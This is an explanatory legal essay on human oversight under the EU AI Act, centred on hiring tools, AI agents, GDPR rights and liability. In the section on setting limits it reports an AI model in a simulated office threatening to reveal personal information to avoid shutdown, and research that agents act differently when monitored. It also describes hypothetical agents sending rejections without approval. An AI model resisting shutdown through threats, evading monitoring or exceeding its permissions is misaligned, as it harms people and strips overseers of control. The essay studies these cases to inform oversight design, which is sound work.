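The rules for open models are poorly coordinated. Article 53(2) exempts many of them from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b), unless they pose systemic risk, but Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement. The software firm could download such a model from a company that does not know the firm exists, have no right to its documentation, and still need an agreement with that company. One advantage is that the downloaded model would stay the same until the firm replaced it.

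Many software firms get access to a model through a cloud company, and Schnurr notes that they may then have no contract with the model provider. Others build on a general-purpose system whose supplier uses another company's model, as Microsoft's Copilot does with OpenAI's, and that supplier may also lack full information about the model. In both cases, the software firm's contract should require the intermediary to pass on notices and known problems, because the firm may have no other way to get them.

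### How an employer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system in three situations and takes on the provider's duties, including designing the system for human oversight.

An employer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. For example, a large company that presents the ranking tool on its intranet as its own product would become responsible for a design it did not choose. Only this one of the three rules expressly allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, so a company that wants its logo on the tool should first agree with the software firm that the firm remains responsible for the design.

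Schnurr illustrates substantial modification with a retailer whose tool ranks external applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department later also uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos from candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Schnurr considers it less clear whether the same is true if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or changes the scoring weights through the vendor's settings page.

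Changes to oversight can have the same effect, and Schnurr lists them among the changes that might affect compliance. But the definition requires a change to the *AI system*. An employer that cuts its recruiters from two to one has probably not modified the tool, though it may have breached Article 26. If the employer disables the block that prevents rejections without a recruiter's approval, it could become the provider, because the tool may need that block to comply with Article 14. If the software firm offered a switch for the block, the change was arguably foreseen, and the firm should have assessed the tool with the block off.

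An employer also becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, even if it doesn't alter the software.

In all three situations, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) usually requires it to cooperate with the new one. The Digital Omnibus specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense for the third situation but seems irrelevant to the first two, where the system was already high-risk.

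### Ranking applicants with a chatbot

Suppose an employer gives all its office staff a general-purpose chatbot. A recruiter pastes in a job description and 40 CVs and asks for the ten best applicants. The chatbot returns a numbered list with a convincing reason for each choice, and the employer makes this its normal way of screening applicants.

The chatbot's supplier designed the chat window for conversation, and the employer added nothing for overseeing its use in hiring. The recruiter can ignore the list or stop the chatbot mid-answer, which covers a small part of Article 14. But the chat window does not show how accurately the chatbot ranks nurses, how it treats different groups, or which of the 30 missing applicants almost made the list. If the recruiter corrects the list and later asks for a new one, the new list may not reflect the correction.

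If the supplier has clearly excluded hiring, the employer becomes the new provider and has to fill these gaps itself. Before using the chatbot, it would need to test it on applications, build a suitable screen, write the technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment. Few human resources departments could do this, so most would be better off buying a purpose-built tool or keeping the chatbot out of the selection process.

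Much everyday use is harder to classify. Schnurr describes recruiters who rank candidates themselves but have a chatbot summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Another example is university teachers who use a chatbot to draft exam questions and sample solutions but grade the answers by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether such uses are close enough to a high-risk purpose, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers.

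That would be a real burden, but a high threshold would let an employer obtain a ranking by calling it something else. A sensible test is whether the chatbot rates or ranks people. Summarising one CV at a time might count as preparation if the summary does not evaluate the applicant. A comparison that ends with "strongest overall: candidate 7" is a recommendation, which the Commission interprets as going beyond preparing for the decision.

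### Usage terms that forbid hiring

The outcome depends heavily on what the chatbot's supplier has written about its use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk by default if its supplier presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as CV ranking is for any capable chatbot. On this reading, the supplier would have to meet Article 14's requirements for use in hiring even if it had never considered recruiters.

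| What the supplier's materials say | Who is the provider for hiring | Help for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot suits any task, with no exclusions. | The supplier | The supplier must itself meet Article 14. |
| The terms forbid hiring, but the sales page shows the chatbot ranking CVs. | The supplier | The supplier must itself meet Article 14. |
| The product is only for writing advertisements, but nothing forbids changing it into a high-risk system. | The employer | The supplier must cooperate under Article 25(2). |
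| All materials clearly forbid high-risk uses. | The employer | The supplier has no duty to cooperate under Article 25(2). |

The first two rows depend on the draft. In May 2026, the Commission was also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

These rules give suppliers of general chatbots a strong reason to forbid high-risk uses, because a clear ban places little burden on them and frees them from both Article 14 and the duty to help. An employer that ignores the ban then has sole responsibility for designing oversight, although it probably knows less about the system than anyone else in the chain. The prospect of that responsibility deters employers who know the rule, but those who ignore the ban anyway will rarely have the means to build good oversight. The ban is also hard to enforce, because a chatbot used to rank applicants looks the same from outside as one used to draft letters.

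If the model provider's terms ban use in hiring tools, the Act still expects a written agreement between the software firm and the model provider, because Article 25(4) has no exemption like the one in Article 25(2). But a firm that builds a hiring tool in breach of those terms is in a weak position to ask for an agreement, and it remains fully responsible under Article 14.

### What changes with AI agents

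AI agents can use tools such as email, calendars and databases. Suppose the employer tells an agent to arrange interviews for a nursing post by Friday. The agent reads the applications, picks ten candidates, books their interviews and emails rejections to everyone else. The employer decided which accounts the agent could use, so it largely determined what the agent could do wrong. An agent that can only read applications may produce a bad list, but one that can also send email can reject 290 people before anyone looks at the list, and some of them may accept other jobs before the employer corrects the mistake.

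A vendor that sells an agent for recruitment is the provider, and Article 14 applies to it in the usual way. A general agent is harder to classify. An employer might ask one to "deal with the HR inbox", and the agent might start sorting applicants without being told to. Schnurr argues that the rule on changes of purpose is not well suited to this situation, because the purpose results from the agent's behaviour and not from anyone's deliberate choice. But the employer chose to give the agent access to the inbox and could reasonably have expected job applications there, so guidelines on Article 25 could treat such access as evidence of purpose.

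*Regulating AI Agents* points out that the suppliers of an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, which leaves contracts as the main way to obtain their cooperation. But even a contract may be unrealistic. Schnurr observes that an agent may connect to a search engine only while it is running, and the search company may not know that it has become part of a high-risk system. The search engine does not qualify for the open-source exemption just because it is free to use.

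Problems can also arise between systems that each work as intended. Schnurr's paper on modifications describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to set alarm thresholds on the ward. An update improves the risk estimates for elderly patients, but the ward system was tested with the old estimates and may perform worse with the new ones. A nurse who oversees the alarms has no obvious way to notice this, because nobody has changed the ward system.

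### The case against Article 14(4)

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the five abilities in Article 14(4) presuppose that people can follow the system's relevant behaviour in real time and that it is technically feasible to stop or reverse its actions. The paper considers this kind of control difficult to establish over agents, which may act too fast and on too large a scale for a person to follow. An automatic emergency stop works only if someone has predicted the events that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. Close oversight also costs money and reduces the autonomy that people buy agents for.

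The paper's opening example shows why checking actions one at a time may not be enough. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop for a month. Claude found products that staff wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later trial in Anthropic's offices, with improved models and better oversight tools, went much better, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal. An overseer might have approved any one of the discounts as good customer service, and would have seen that there were too many only by checking the accounts.

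The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. It is less convincing as a reading of Article 14(4), which does not mention real time and requires that people can "disregard, override *or* reverse" an output. A provider could comply without making every action reversible if people can stop irreversible actions before they take effect. For instance, the agent could hold its rejection emails for three days so that recruiters can withdraw any of them. An agent that sends irreversible rejections immediately, with no chance for anyone to stop them, probably fails Article 14 because of its design, rather than because the article is unsuited to agents.

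If recruiters have to check each of the 290 rejections properly, the agent may not save enough time to justify buying it. The employer could give recruiters a single button that approves all the rejections at once, but few would then read them. Holding the emails while recruiters check borderline cases and a random sample would take much less time than a full check, but some wrong rejections would still go out.

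### Setting limits in advance

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people do more of the oversight before the agent acts. They give it a "normative agenda", a set of rules, constraints and values, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. The agent then works independently within those limits. Afterwards, people review its logs and its reasons and adjust the agenda for the next task. People can still intervene while the agent is working, and the agenda specifies when they need to.

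The paper's example is an agent that handles a research leader's email, dozens of messages an hour. If the leader had to approve every reply, the agent would save hardly any time. Occasional checks of overall patterns would be too coarse to protect the leader's priorities, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. An experienced secretary would pick up these priorities from colleagues and conversation, but the leader has to state them explicitly to the agent because it cannot be relied on to learn them that way.

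For the hiring agent, recruiters might allow it to sort applications and book interviews, forbid it to reject anyone without approval, and require it to pass on every application with a foreign qualification. After each vacancy, they would check what it did and revise the rules. The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, which could look like this in hiring:

| Failure | Invented example |
|---|---|
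| Specification | The recruiters forbid rejections without approval but forget about "position filled" notices, which have the same effect. |
| Translation | They ask for care with foreign qualifications, but the software's rule recognises only university degrees. |
| Compliance | The agent has the correct rule and sends a rejection anyway. |
| Inspection | The log records the rejection, but nobody reads it. |

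One legal objection is that people would set these limits beforehand, whereas Article 14(1) requires that they be able to oversee the system while it is in use. The paper's answer is that setting up each task, carrying it out and reviewing it are all phases of the agent's operation. This is convincing if recruiters set limits for each vacancy and examine the results, but not if the vendor wrote the rules once and recruiters could neither see nor change them.

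*Regulating AI Agents* itself raises the practical objection that if people cannot predict every event that should trigger an emergency stop, they cannot predict every situation in which an agent should ask for help either. Limits on types of action avoid much of this problem. For example, a rule that the agent may not contact applicants without approval protects them even after earlier errors that nobody foresaw. The rule does not improve a bad shortlist, so the recruiters still have to check a sample of the applications the agent left out.

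A provider should enforce important limits outside the model where it can, because an instruction in the agent's prompt works only if the agent follows it. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a simulated office in which Claude learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal someone's personal information unless they cancelled the plan. It also cites research suggesting that agents can behave differently when they expect monitoring. An agent without access to the email account cannot send a rejection through it, however it interprets its instructions.

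This suggests a workable division of tasks, in which the provider builds the permission settings, approval queue and logs and chooses cautious defaults, and the employer sets the limits for its own vacancies. If the instructions for use tell the employer to set those limits, the better reading of Article 26 is that it must. A provider that offers a setting that lets the agent send rejections without approval has to assess whether people can still oversee the agent effectively with that setting on. An employer that connects an email tool the provider never planned for may have substantially modified the system and taken on the duty to design the oversight itself.

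## Who answers when oversight fails

Suppose a nurse applies to a private hospital after three years at home with her children. The ranking tool treats the break as missing experience and puts her 240th out of 300, although she is one of the best applicants, and the hospital rejects her. Its two recruiters could have corrected the ranking but did not, for one of three reasons:

- The screen showed a low score without the reason for it. The recruiters read her application, assumed that the tool had found a weakness they had missed, and left the ranking alone.
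- The screen explained the score, but the recruiters had 250 applications each that day and never opened hers.
- The screen hid the reason and the recruiters had no time.

She loses the same job each time, but the legal consequences differ. The table assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Cause | Who risks a fine under the AI Act | Whom she can most easily sue | The hardest thing to prove |
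|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reason | The software firm | The hospital | That the career break lowered her score |
| No time | The hospital | The hospital | That the workload breached Article 26 |
| Both | Both companies | The hospital | For damages from the firm, that a better screen would have changed the result |

### Fines for the provider and the deployer

Article 99 lets member states set the penalties but caps the fines. Breaches of the provider's duties in Article 16 or the deployer's duties in Article 26 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Article 16 requires providers to make their systems comply with Article 14, so these fines can apply to a provider whose system gives recruiters a screen they cannot interpret.

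For small and medium-sized companies, the ceiling is the lower of the two figures. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million can therefore be fined at most €300,000, while a hospital group with €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million. The software firm's ceiling is far below that of one large customer, even though its interface may mislead recruiters at a hundred employers.

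If the screen hid the reason for the score, the market surveillance authority has to show that the design did not enable recruiters to interpret the score. It can do that from the technical documentation and the tool itself. The hospital has probably complied with Article 26, unless its recruiters reported that the scores made no sense and managers kept using the tool anyway.

If the recruiters had no time, the authority can easily establish the breach when the instructions for use set a minimum of four minutes per application. Without such a figure, it has to rely on the vaguer duty to provide "necessary support".

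If the provider and the deployer both failed in their duties, each answers for its own breach. Article 99(7) requires the authority to consider each one's degree of responsibility, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, how many people it affected and what it gained financially. The hospital saved the salary of a third recruiter, which could increase its fine.

The authority does not have to prove in any of these cases that the breach was the reason the nurse didn't get the job. That makes a fine easier to impose than damages, but she receives none of the money. If she had applied to a public hospital, there might be no fine, because each member state decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

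Two authorities may have to deal with the same rejection. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. If such a company sells the ranking tool, the AI Office examines the tool's screen while a national authority examines the hospital's staffing. The AI Office can also impose a periodic penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to carry out the Office's decision. The two authorities will need to share what they find, because the provider and the hospital each have an interest in blaming the other.

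### The right to complain

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The nurse could complain, and so could a trade union or one of the recruiters. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority takes complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handles them under its own procedures. The article does not entitle her to a decision on her case. The European Commission's *Recital 170* says this right adds to the remedies people already have under EU and national law, so she does not have to complain before going to court.

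The right to complain under Article 85 has applied since August 2026, but until December 2027 an authority cannot find that a hiring tool breaches Article 14 or that an employer breaches Article 26. A complaint today has to concern a rule that already applies, such as the ban on inferring people's emotions at work. There must also be an authority to receive it, and the Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that several member states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

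Once the rules apply, a complaint to an equality body may be more productive. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The nurse has no such access, but an equality body could use it to find out whether the firm had tested how its tool treats career breaks.

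### The right to an explanation

If a hospital uses an AI system to help decide whether to hire a nurse, the nurse's right to an explanation under Article 86 is against the hospital, not the software firm. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of a system listed in Annex III that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded. The right applies even if a human recruiter made the decision.

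If the recruiters never opened her application, an honest account of the tool's role has to include that fact, which would be valuable evidence for her. If the screen hid the reason for the score, the hospital may be unable to explain the main elements of its decision. It still owes the explanation, so it needs a way to get the reason from the software firm.

Enforcement is weaker for Article 86, the right to an explanation, than for Article 26. Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so any penalty for refusing an explanation depends on the rules the member state has set under its general duty to punish infringements.

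Like the provider's reporting duties, the right under Article 86 has no practical effect on the ranking tool before December 2027. The Commission took this view of Article 86 when presenting its proposed postponement, in slides circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

An explanation does not compensate anyone, but the European consumer organisation BEUC points out in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can rarely contest a decision without one.

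### When a score is itself a decision

The nurse has a stronger claim today under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the right applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

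The Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made it much riskier for an employer to argue that a recruiter's final click takes it outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts. Banks used its scores when deciding on loans, and SCHUFA argued that it only prepared decisions that the banks took. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

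Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling places the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR on the credit agency as well as the lender. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided those duties by leaving the last step to the lender, which could not explain a score it had not calculated.

A ranking tool differs from SCHUFA's scoring in who controls the data. SCHUFA scored people for its own business, while a software firm that processes applications only on the hospital's instructions is usually a "processor" under the GDPR, so the hospital is responsible for both the scoring and the rejection. A recruitment platform that keeps its own profiles of candidates and sells scores to many employers would be much closer to SCHUFA.

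Why oversight failed also matters. If the recruiters never opened low-ranked applications, a low score almost always led to a rejection, and the nurse can argue that the hospital drew strongly on it. Four changes in 30,000 rankings would support her, although the hospital could reply that its recruiters read the applications independently and happened to agree. If they read hers carefully but saw only an unexplained score, a person probably made the decision and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring that a person be a necessary step in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to correct the system. A hospital can therefore comply with Article 22 while using a tool that fails Article 14.

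Where Article 22 applies, automated decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. They can also ask how the decision came about. In a 2025 case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had turned away because of a credit score, the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then assesses it (Arthur Cox, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, 2025).

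The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc argues that, because of the GDPR, Article 86 may therefore have limited practical impact. In hiring, however, the two could complement each other, because Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. A nurse who does not know whether anyone read her job application should rely on both.

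Data protection authorities can already fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for violating these rights, which is more than the AI Act allows for poor oversight. The nurse can also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. She has to prove an infringement, actual damage and a causal link, and the hospital is not liable if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

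### Suing over the lost job

A private employer generally doesn't have to hire the best applicant, so a bad ranking alone may give the nurse no claim. If the tool had misread her CV because of its two-column layout, she could demand that the hospital correct the data, but she might struggle to get compensation for missing out on the job.

Her career break changes this, because more women than men take time off to care for children. A rule that penalises such breaks may be indirect sex discrimination unless the hospital can justify it. Under EU equality law, she has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the hospital then has to prove that there was none. The hospital cannot defend itself by blaming the tool, because the hospital made the decision and she does not have to prove that it was at fault.

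She still needs those initial facts, and an opaque tool makes them hard to find. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant has no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to give any information. A hospital that cannot explain its ranking therefore risks having that held against it in court.

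Suing the software firm is harder because she has no contract with it. In Germany, for example, people can claim damages for the breach of a law intended to protect them, but the courts would have to decide whether Article 14 is such a law. She would also have to show that the poor screen caused her loss.

Causation is hardest to prove when both companies failed. The software firm can argue that a better screen would not have helped, since nobody opened her application, and the hospital can argue that more time would not have helped, since the screen hid the reason. Both may be right, because correcting only one failure might have changed nothing. If a court required the nurse to show that each breach on its own made the difference, neither company would pay. National laws treat such cases differently. Her discrimination claim avoids the problem because the hospital is responsible for the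 rejection however the two failures combined.

### Product liability and the withdrawn directive

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover the loss of a job or discrimination alone, so it will matter more to patients than to the nurse.

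If a doctor overlooks an unsafe dose because an insulin pump's screen hides the warning, and the patient is injured, the patient can sue the pump's manufacturer but has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. Bauer notes that the directive provides for disclosure of evidence and for rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Breaching a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury also creates a presumption of defect. Once Article 14 applies to the pump in August 2028, failing to meet it could therefore help the patient's case.

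If the screen was good but the hospital had given the doctor 60 pumps to watch, the directive offers the patient little help, because it generally does not cover those who only use a product. The patient would have to sue the hospital under national law, typically for negligence. If both the screen and the staffing were at fault, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the hospital, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards.

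Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover only products placed on the market after that date. A directive does not by itself give people claims against private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on the older national rules until the new law takes effect.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have dealt more directly with oversight. In some fault-based claims, it would have let courts presume that a breach had caused the AI system's harmful output. These breaches included a provider's failure to design a high-risk system for effective oversight and a deployer's failure to follow the instructions for use. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and according to Bauer, no replacement has been proposed.

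Even under this directive, the nurse's claim might have failed because the hospital's two recruiters were involved, however little they did. According to Wilson and colleagues, the directive left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe a system vaguely as having a "human in the loop". Its recitals excluded harm from a human decision for which the AI had only provided information or advice.

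### The person nearest to the failure

The recruiters may take the blame within the hospital. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame, even with little control over what happened, and so protect the system and the companies behind it.

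One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control-room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Accounts of the accident nevertheless emphasised the operators' mistakes. The nurse's recruiters would be in a similar position if they had trusted a score because the screen hid the reason for it.

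Article 26 could encourage such blame, because without it the hospital might find it harder to name anyone. The article requires the hospital to assign oversight to identifiable people and to give them competence, training and authority. After a failure, the hospital can produce a training certificate and a log entry and argue that a qualified person with full power to correct the ranking chose not to.

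But Article 26 places the duty on the hospital. Fines under Article 99 apply to "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers and other companies in the supply chain, but not an employee who oversees a system, so an authority cannot fine a recruiter for missing an error. The requirement to provide support also gives recruiters a defence. If the hospital dismisses one for overlooking the nurse's application, the recruiter can point to the workload of 250 applications a day, and the dismissal may draw an authority's attention to it.

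Article 26 makes it harder to shift legal blame onto overseers, but it has no rule against dismissing them, so it does little to protect them from blame at work. Even the legal protection depends on whether the authority examines what the overseer saw on screen and their workload, as well as the log entry.

### What a contract can and cannot shift

The hospital and the software firm can divide the cost of failures in their contract. The firm might give an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse the hospital for claims that result from a hidden reason or a ranking error. In return, the hospital might agree to reimburse the firm if the hospital's recruiters spent less time on each application than the instructions require. A hospital that accepts more of the risk can ask for a lower price.

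An indemnity covers the hospital's losses only within the limits set by the contract. Suppose ten women each win €9,000 from the hospital and the firm has capped its liability at the annual fee of €40,000. The hospital pays the other €50,000 even if the firm was entirely at fault. If both were at fault, they will argue about how to split the loss unless the contract sets their shares.

The contract should also cover access to information. The hospital could require the firm to explain an individual score within a week, so that the hospital can answer the nurse, and to keep the tool's logs for as long as she can sue. These terms may be worth more to the hospital than a generous indemnity, because without the records it cannot show that the firm caused the error.

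A contract cannot remove duties under public law. The firm cannot pay the hospital to take over its Article 14 duty, nor can the hospital make the firm responsible for choosing the hospital's recruiters. The Act allows an exception for a company that puts its own name on a system. If the firm breaches Article 14, the authority fines the firm regardless of the contract. Whether the firm can then recover the fine from the hospital depends on national law, and a clause allowing it to do so would weaken the fine's deterrent effect.

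The two companies also cannot use their contract to take away the rights of people outside it. The nurse can still sue the hospital for discrimination even if the firm has promised to bear the cost. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person by contract.

### Compensation as a sign of good oversight

Bauer proposes using contracts to show which providers offer real oversight. A client cannot tell from an AI-produced document whether competent people oversaw it. A provider could therefore promise to pay if the work fails. Providers with competent people would rarely have to pay, but the promise would be expensive for those without them.

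The promise must exceed the client's loss if some failures go unproven:

Minimum pledge = client's loss ÷ probability of proving the failure

If a failure costs the client €10,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the pledge has to be at least €20,000. In Bauer's model, proof becomes harder when the AI that checks the work shares a base model with the AI that produced it, since both may make the same mistake. If this lowers the chance of proof to 40%, the minimum pledge rises to €25,000. The provider also needs enough capital or insurance to pay the pledge, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

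The last condition is uncertain because courts may treat a payment far above the actual loss as an unenforceable penalty. In English law, such a payment can be enforced if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer suggests that maintaining people's ability to step in could be such an interest, but thinks courts will recognise it only if clients value and pay for that ability, and clients will pay only if courts enforce pledges large enough to demonstrate it. The market may therefore stay at ordinary compensation. Insurers could have the same effect by refusing to cover AI failures, and restoring the cover later might not bring the larger pledges back.

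Bauer discloses running a compliance and strategy firm and having published a book for practitioners that draws on this research. The model's figures are calibrated, not estimated from market data. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question.

Bauer's proposal suits expert services better than hiring. It assumes that the provider employs the people who step in, but here the hospital employs the recruiters, so the software firm would be risking its money on working conditions at another company. Wrong rejections are also rarely discovered. If one in 20 were, the pledge would have to be 20 times the loss. Bauer's claim that only such a pledge can certify oversight is too strong, since a test with planted errors can provide some evidence before anyone suffers a loss.

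A pledge to the hospital would not compensate the nurse either. The firm could promise to pay wrongly rejected applicants directly, which would give applicants a reason to look for errors. They would still need an explanation to learn that they had a claim.
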